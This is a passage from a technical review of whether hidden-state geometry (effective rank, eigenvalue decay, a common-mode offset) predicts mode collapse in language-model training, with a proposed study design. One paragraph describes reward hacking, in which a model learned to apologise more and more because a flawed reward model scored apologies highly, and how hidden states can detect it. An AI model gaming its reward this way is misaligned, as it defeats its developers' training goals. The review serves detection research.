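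PPO limits how far each update can change the probability of an action, but Moalla and colleagues explain why this limit can fail to prevent such sudden damage. When different situations have nearly parallel feature vectors, an update meant for one also changes the agent's behaviour in the others, and the limit does not prevent this. Penalising large changes in the inputs to the last hidden layer's units kept rank higher and prevented the performance collapse in two Atari games. This supports a causal role for the representations, but the networks were small, had no normalisation layers, and were not transformers.

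### What has been reproduced in language models

Researchers have reproduced parts of this pattern in language models, though not in preference training. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether long pretraining makes a model slower to learn something new. They trained transformers with 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings, on eight languages in rotation and regularly tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually became slower to learn, and the decline began later in larger ones.

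That reproduces the loss of learning ability but not its link to rank. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared the decline with three internal measures, but rank was not one of them. None of the three tracked the decline reliably. For example, the share of nearly inactive units in the 12-million-parameter model stopped rising while the model's ability to learn kept getting worse.

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, came closer to testing the link itself. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that completes simple web tasks by clicking and typing. At a moderately high learning rate, GRPO cut success on test episodes from the supervised model's 49% to 33% and sharply reduced effective rank in the late layers. Returning either the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks to their earlier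 weights recovered the agent's performance. On tasks where GRPO did help, late-layer rank rose along with success.

But doubling the learning rate again reduced success to zero while effective rank stayed at or above its original level. Effective rank had tracked the milder failure but did not reflect this complete one. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, effective rank and success no longer rose and fell together.

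## Geometric measures as training diagnostics

Effective rank could still be a useful warning even though hidden states and outputs can collapse separately, because a signal can predict a failure without causing it. Its usefulness depends on how well it performs during training compared with sampling from the model.

### What a useful warning requires

A diagnostic for lost output diversity should pass four tests:

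- lead time: it changes before diversity falls, early enough for a developer to lower the learning rate, change the data or stop;
- few false alarms: it rarely crosses its threshold in healthy runs;
- transfer: a threshold chosen on some models and datasets also works on others;
- added value: it improves on cheaper checks, such as token entropy or the similarity of 16 samples per prompt.

False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 training runs collapse, and that a diagnostic catches 8 of them but also fires in 9 of the 90 healthy runs. Of the 17 runs it flags, 9 are healthy. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each check of a healthy run has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 20 checks produce at least one false alarm in about a third of healthy runs.

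Ordinary mode collapse also has no obvious starting point. Karouzos and colleagues measured the Olmo 3 models only at the end of each stage, so their results don't show whether diversity fell suddenly or gradually during SFT. If the fall is gradual, sampling will detect it while most of the diversity remains, and a geometric measure will give less advance warning.

Geometric measures can more easily improve on checks that measure only quality. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while its output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. But sampling several responses per prompt would also have caught that failure, without access to hidden states.

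Effective rank did not reflect two changes that a training diagnostic would need to detect. It rose in Tülu during SFT and DPO while the entropy of a closely related model's answers fell, and it stayed high in a web agent whose success rate had dropped to zero.

### Effective rank in 108 small models

The broadest test of geometric measures as predictors concerns pretraining. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters on 8 to 128 billion tokens, varying the batch size, the learning rate and its schedule, and the weight decay. They compared each model's performance with the effective rank of its unembedding matrix, which was their main interest, and with that of its final-layer hidden states at the last token of each text.

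Models with a higher-rank unembedding usually had lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss of about 6.5, the effective rank of the unembedding ranged from about 10% to 80% of its maximum. Some of the best models had a fairly low rank.

Training settings explain much of this variation. As batch size increased, the rank of the unembedding consistently rose, while loss first improved and then got worse. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, but the smallest models performed best with weak weight decay. Ending training at 10% of the peak learning rate, instead of closer to zero, kept the rank higher and made the loss worse. A developer could not tell from a low rank whether the model had a problem or had been trained with small batches.

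The table shows how effective rank correlated with loss. A negative number means models with a higher rank tended to have lower loss. The adjusted figures control for all the training settings. The last column gives the share of the variation in loss that hidden-state rank explained in cross-validation, beyond what model size, compute and number of tokens explained.

| Loss measured on | Unembedding, raw | Unembedding, adjusted | Hidden states, raw | Hidden states, adjusted | Added by hidden states |
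|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | −0.70 | −0.26 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.2% |
| Program code | −0.67 | −0.22 | 0.83 | 0.17 | −0.3% |
| Training-like text, after compressing the weights | −0.69 | −0.28 | 0.73 | −0.06 | 1.2% |
| Python, after fine-tuning on it | −0.63 | −0.20 | 0.91 | −0.68 | 5.0% |
| Web mathematics, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | −0.22 | 0.91 | −0.31 | 2.3% |

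The raw correlations look strong and have opposite signs for the two kinds of rank, but most nearly vanish after adjustment. Cosine similarity and a measure of how evenly vectors spread across directions did no better. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that none of these measures reliably predicts performance. They advise developers against stopping a run because its effective rank is falling and against adding a training term that keeps rank high.

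The fine-tuning results, which are the closest to post-training, are a partial exception. Among models with comparable settings, those with higher-rank hidden states reached a lower loss on Python, with a correlation of −0.68. The correlation on mathematics was also negative but weaker. But hidden-state rank explained at most 5% more of the variation in loss.

Removing the effects of model size and token count with a linear fit cut the hidden-state correlation on training-like text from 0.77 to about −0.01, but removing them with a standard scaling law cut it only to 0.67. The scaling law may have fitted these models poorly, so the figures that control for every setting are a better guide.

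A comparison with Pythia suggests that a sudden fall in rank may be more informative than a low rank. The 14-million-parameter Pythia model gets worse late in pretraining, just as the rank of its unembedding drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a nearly identical model that showed neither change. When they trained it on less data with smaller batches, the rank sank gradually to a much lower level, yet the loss never rose. Monitoring for sudden drops would have avoided the false alarm that a low-rank threshold would have raised in that run. Although this is only one comparison, it favours tracking changes in rank within a run over comparing rank across runs.

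Parts of this study don't apply to mode collapse. It measured performance rather than output diversity, and its models had at most 768 hidden dimensions and no preference training. It also compared finished models that differed in many settings, whereas a developer monitoring DPO would follow one model from a known starting point. The warning about training settings probably still applies, since post-training recipes also differ in batch size and weight decay. Li, Agrawal and colleagues' rank measurements in Tülu come from a single recipe, so they cannot show how much those settings matter.

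### An early measure that did predict something

Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, report a more encouraging result, also from pretraining. They trained families of models that differed only in batch size, with the learning rate tuned for each. Early in training, they computed the eigenvalues of the hidden states on a fixed set of texts and measured how steeply the smaller ones decayed. Models with flatter decay later needed fewer tokens to reach a target loss. The average rank correlation within a family was 0.97 for 12-layer models and 0.95 for models with 36 or 48 layers, the largest of which had 3.57 billion parameters.

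Those correlations rest on few points. The 36-layer families had at most four batch sizes each, and chance would put four items in the right order 1 time in 24. Batch size may also explain both the decay and the number of tokens needed. In a check with different random seeds, runs with the same batch size had much more similar eigenvalues than runs with different batch sizes. The measure may therefore identify a good batch size but fail to distinguish good runs from bad ones at the same settings, as a monitor must.

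The result also depends on which eigenvalues and layers are measured. Liu, Paquette and Sous fitted the decay to the 100th through 200th eigenvalues in the smallest models and to the 400th through 800th in the largest. In early and middle layers, the correlations were weak or had the wrong sign. Kulkarni and colleagues found that batch size barely changed the effective rank of hidden states, possibly because effective rank summarises the whole spectrum and can hide a change in one part of it.

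In both studies, geometry reflected how a model was trained. Liu, Paquette and Sous found that models trained with different batch sizes had different eigenvalues even when their loss was the same. *NerVE* (2026), which tracks eigenvalues inside feed-forward layers during training, found distinct patterns for different optimisers, activation functions and types of normalisation. A fixed threshold for effective rank is therefore unlikely to transfer between training recipes.

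### How much warning the offset gives

The strongest evidence for an early warning in preference training comes from the common-mode offset, the shared shift in hidden states that can make a model repeat one token. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues examined nine models that collapsed, using snapshots taken every 50 steps. In seven, the token that eventually took over was already among the eight tokens the offset favoured most, up to 1,200 steps earlier. Ranking accuracy had levelled off long before and gave no warning.

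However, the researchers read this signal only from completed runs, when they knew which token to look for. Every offset has eight tokens it favours most, even in a healthy run, so a developer watching that list during training could not tell from it whether a collapse was coming.

The dose compares the offset's boost to a token with that token's original disadvantage. It comes closer to a usable alarm because it has a natural threshold of 1. The dose passed 1 before the takeover in all nine models, but these models were chosen because they collapsed, so they can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate. Llama-3.2-3B would have triggered a false alarm, since its dose passed 1 without a collapse. The dose would also have missed the SimPO model whose text broke down without a dominant token.

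The length of the offset is easier to compute but harder to interpret. It was 67 in Llama-3.2-3B, and 80 and 329 in OLMo 3 and Qwen models that collapsed. It may be more useful within a single run. When the researchers overtrained a model that had already been through SFT, the offset's length grew from 33 to 77 as the model's responses got worse. The preference margin, the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, also transfers poorly between models. One token began to dominate at a margin of 13 to 27 nats in OLMo 3 and 44 to 59 nats in OLMo 2.

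The paper's one real forecast uses no geometry. In two earlier runs that trained all of Llama-2-7B's weights, collapse began once the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far reached about $1.7\times10^{-4}$. The researchers wrote down in advance that a third run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. A geometric alarm should also have to beat this kind of forecast, at least when a developer repeats a familiar training recipe.

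The offset caught some collapses that simple counts of repeated text missed. These collapses began only after the visible answer had ended, kept changing the text slightly, or cycled through forms of one word. The researchers did not test whether the offset also improves on token entropy or on comparing several samples. All this evidence concerns catastrophic failure, not the ordinary loss of diversity in a fluent assistant.

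Hidden states can also reveal reward hacking, in which a language model exploits flaws in its reward model. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model apologised more and more until training collapsed. The similarities among hidden states differed clearly between responses that exploited the reward and normal ones. With labelled examples, this difference can be used to detect reward hacking, but it doesn't show that hacking can be predicted in advance. The hidden states for the same response also changed considerably during training, so a detector built at one checkpoint might fail at a later one.

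### What the measurements cost

Measuring effective rank may be no faster than sampling responses. Li, Agrawal and colleagues used up to 7.7 million tokens per checkpoint in their pretraining measurements, while sampling 16 responses of 200 tokens to each of 500 prompts takes 1.6 million. A model processes existing text much faster per token than it writes new text, because it can handle all the positions at once, so the two methods may take a similar amount of time. Measuring effective rank on a smaller set of texts takes less time but biases the estimate.

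Anyone who computes effective rank can also compute token entropy on the same texts with little extra computation, because the pass through the model that produces the hidden states also produces the next-token probabilities. Effective rank is therefore useful as an additional training diagnostic only if it predicts something that token entropy does not.

The offset takes far less computation to measure than effective rank, because an average is much easier to estimate than a covariance matrix with thousands of rows. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues usually estimated the offset from only 80 responses, or about 15,000 tokens at the average length in their general-purpose data, though this also required a second pass through the base model. A developer could check the offset every few minutes and run the slower measurements only when it changes.

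Geometric monitoring is easiest to justify in SFT and DPO, where training uses a fixed dataset and generates no responses. In reinforcement learning, the model already generates several responses to each prompt, so a developer can measure their diversity with little more computation than it takes to run an embedding model.

### Rewarding and penalising geometry

Some researchers also use geometry to steer training. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025 as *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*) introduces the most direct example, VERL. This method treats the effective rank of the hidden states in a response as a measure of exploration. It also tracks how quickly that rank changes as the response grows (its velocity) and how quickly the velocity changes (its acceleration). VERL uses the acceleration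 to set how much it rewards high rank and how much it rewards rising rank, then uses the result to adjust the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

VERL improved both first-attempt accuracy and pass@$k$ with several models and two reinforcement learning algorithms. The 2025 version reports a gain of up to 21.4 percentage points on questions from China's 2024 college entrance examination. During ordinary GRPO training, effective rank across the dataset rose as validation scores improved, but in Tülu, rank fell during RLVR. The two results may not conflict, because VERL measures text the model has just written. A response of 50 tokens can have an effective rank of at most 50, so longer responses can score higher even if their content is no more varied.

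In the VERL paper's own analysis, high effective rank within a response sometimes went with errors, and acceleration separated correct from incorrect reasoning better than rank did. VERL also combines rank with two other signals, so its gains don't show that a higher rank is better in itself.

*ReLaX* measures how hidden states change from one token to the next and argues that this guides exploration better than token entropy does. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) gives a bonus to responses whose hidden states in the pretrained model look new, and found that this improved both diversity and pass@$k$. This result is evidence that hidden states contain useful information about variety, but it concerns differences between responses, not the effective rank of a fixed set of texts.

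### When similar hidden states help

If spread were good in itself, pulling hidden states together should make a model worse. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, did this during RLVR and improved the model's reasoning. Their method, Hidden-Align, takes the correct solutions to a mathematics problem and finds the token just before each one states its final answer. It then adds a loss that falls as the final-layer hidden states $h_i$ at that position become more alike:

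$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = 1-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

where $P$ is the set of pairs of correct solutions. These hidden states were already similar, with an average cosine of about 0.84. Over eight benchmarks, the extra loss raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 52.0% to 58.2%, and it also helped models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Pass@$k$ rose for most values of $k$, so the gain did not come at the expense of rarer successes.

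The researchers also tried pushing hidden states apart. The table gives average accuracy on four of the benchmarks.

| Change to the 4-billion-parameter model's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Pull correct solutions together | 49.7% |
| Push all solutions apart | 45.3% |
| Push incorrect solutions apart | 44.4% |
| Pull all solutions together | 42.6% |
| Push correct and incorrect solutions away from each other | 41.2% |
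| Pull correct solutions together and push all solutions apart | 39.9% |

Wang, Yuan and colleagues write that only pulling correct solutions together gave a consistent improvement, but their own figures show that pushing all solutions apart also beat ordinary training on all four benchmarks. Combining the two changes hurt performance. Since opposite changes each helped on their own, part of the benefit may come from any mild disturbance of training, or from reporting the best checkpoint of each run. Repeated runs with different seeds would show how much of the difference is chance.

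The effect is also sensitive to the weight of the extra loss. Multiplying that weight by five pushed accuracy below that of ordinary training, and multiplying it by ten made training diverge. The method also runs the model over the solutions an extra time to collect their hidden states, although the paper describes it as free of overhead.

Hidden-Align still counts against the idea that more spread is always better. Correct solutions to one problem should agree on the answer, so it makes sense for their hidden states to be similar just before it. The loss does not apply to the earlier steps, where solutions may use different methods. A single effective-rank figure combines these useful differences in method with unhelpful differences in the conclusion. In a related result on training data, *Angles Don't Lie* found that models learned more from examples whose hidden states pointed in similar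 directions, and that choosing such examples made training more than 2.5 times as efficient.

### When the measure becomes the target

A geometric measure that is useful for monitoring training may stop being useful once training optimises it. Training could raise effective rank by adding variation in directions that the unembedding barely uses, which would leave the outputs almost the same. Rewarding effective rank would reinforce this change just as much as one that made the responses more varied.

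Li, Javanmardi and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised the offset. They excluded the offset from the ranking loss and penalised its length, how strongly it favours particular tokens, or both. Four models then trained for up to three times the usual number of steps without one token taking over, and with little loss of ranking accuracy. But when they trained OLMo models for six times as long, the failure partly moved to the component of the change that varies by position. In the runs that still had problems, the offset no longer ranked the troublesome token first at any position, but this component did so at 11% to 23% of positions, so monitoring only the offset would have missed the problem.

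Measuring diversity with a frozen outside model prevents the model in training from changing how the measurement works. In *SD-E2*, Mishra, Lukas and Lahlou (2026) reward a small model for solutions that a fixed embedding model places far apart. The small model could still learn to write strange text that differs only by the embedding model's measure. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reduces the incentive to do so by giving extra weight to responses that are both varied and good. Developers should evaluate the result with a different measure from the one used in training.

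### A study that could test the warning

A direct test would measure hidden states and outputs on the same checkpoints, then check whether those measurements predict failures in held-out runs. It could start with one base model from each of three families, each with about 1 billion parameters, which is small enough to allow many runs. Researchers would fine-tune two separate SFT versions of each model, one on responses from a single teacher and one on responses from many sources. From each SFT version, they would start four separate runs, three using DPO with a weak, medium or strong KL penalty and one using RLVR for comparison. Three random seeds would bring the total to 18 SFT runs and 72 later ones. A few runs at 7 or 8 billion parameters would check whether the findings hold at a more useful size.

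Some additional runs should change only the batch size or the weight decay. Kulkarni and colleagues' results suggest that these settings could change a geometric measure without affecting diversity, so the runs would be a good test for false alarms.

The researchers would save 20 checkpoints per run and take three groups of measurements at each:

- Geometry: effective rank, participation ratio, decay exponent and the average hidden state, at every layer, on fixed sets of web pages and conversations. For the last layer, they would measure both before and after the final normalisation.
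- Outputs: 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts, scored for embedding distance, for functional differences and for differences among acceptable responses only. Contested questions would test whether the model still matches a population's answers and can still argue each side.
- Cheap checks: token entropy on the fixed texts, training loss, KL divergence from the starting model and the sum of the learning rates so far.

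They would also define failure before training starts. One option is that the embedding distance among acceptable responses falls below half its value at the start of the stage and stays there. At each checkpoint $t$ before that point, a simple model would estimate the chance that failure begins within the next two checkpoints:

$$\Pr(\text{failure soon}) = \sigma\big(a + b^\top c_t + w^\top g_t\big)$$

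Here $c_t$ holds the low-compute checks and the current output diversity, and $g_t$ holds the geometric measures, both expressed as changes since the start of the stage. The researchers would fit the formula with and without $g_t$ on two model families and test both versions on the third, then rotate the families. All the seeds for one recipe must stay on the same side of the split, or the formula could score well by fitting patterns specific to that recipe. The researchers should estimate the margin of error by resampling whole runs, because checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

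The number of healthy runs limits what the study can conclude about false alarms. Even if none of 20 healthy runs sets off the alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. With no alarms in 100 healthy runs, that upper bound falls to about 3%.

A final set of runs would test whether the loss of effective rank causes the loss of output diversity, by adding a mild penalty that holds rank steady during DPO. If diversity falls as much as it does without the penalty, the loss of rank was not causing it. The geometric measures could still be worth monitoring, but only if they warn of the fall at least one checkpoint earlier than the 16 samples do, at the same rate of false alarms.
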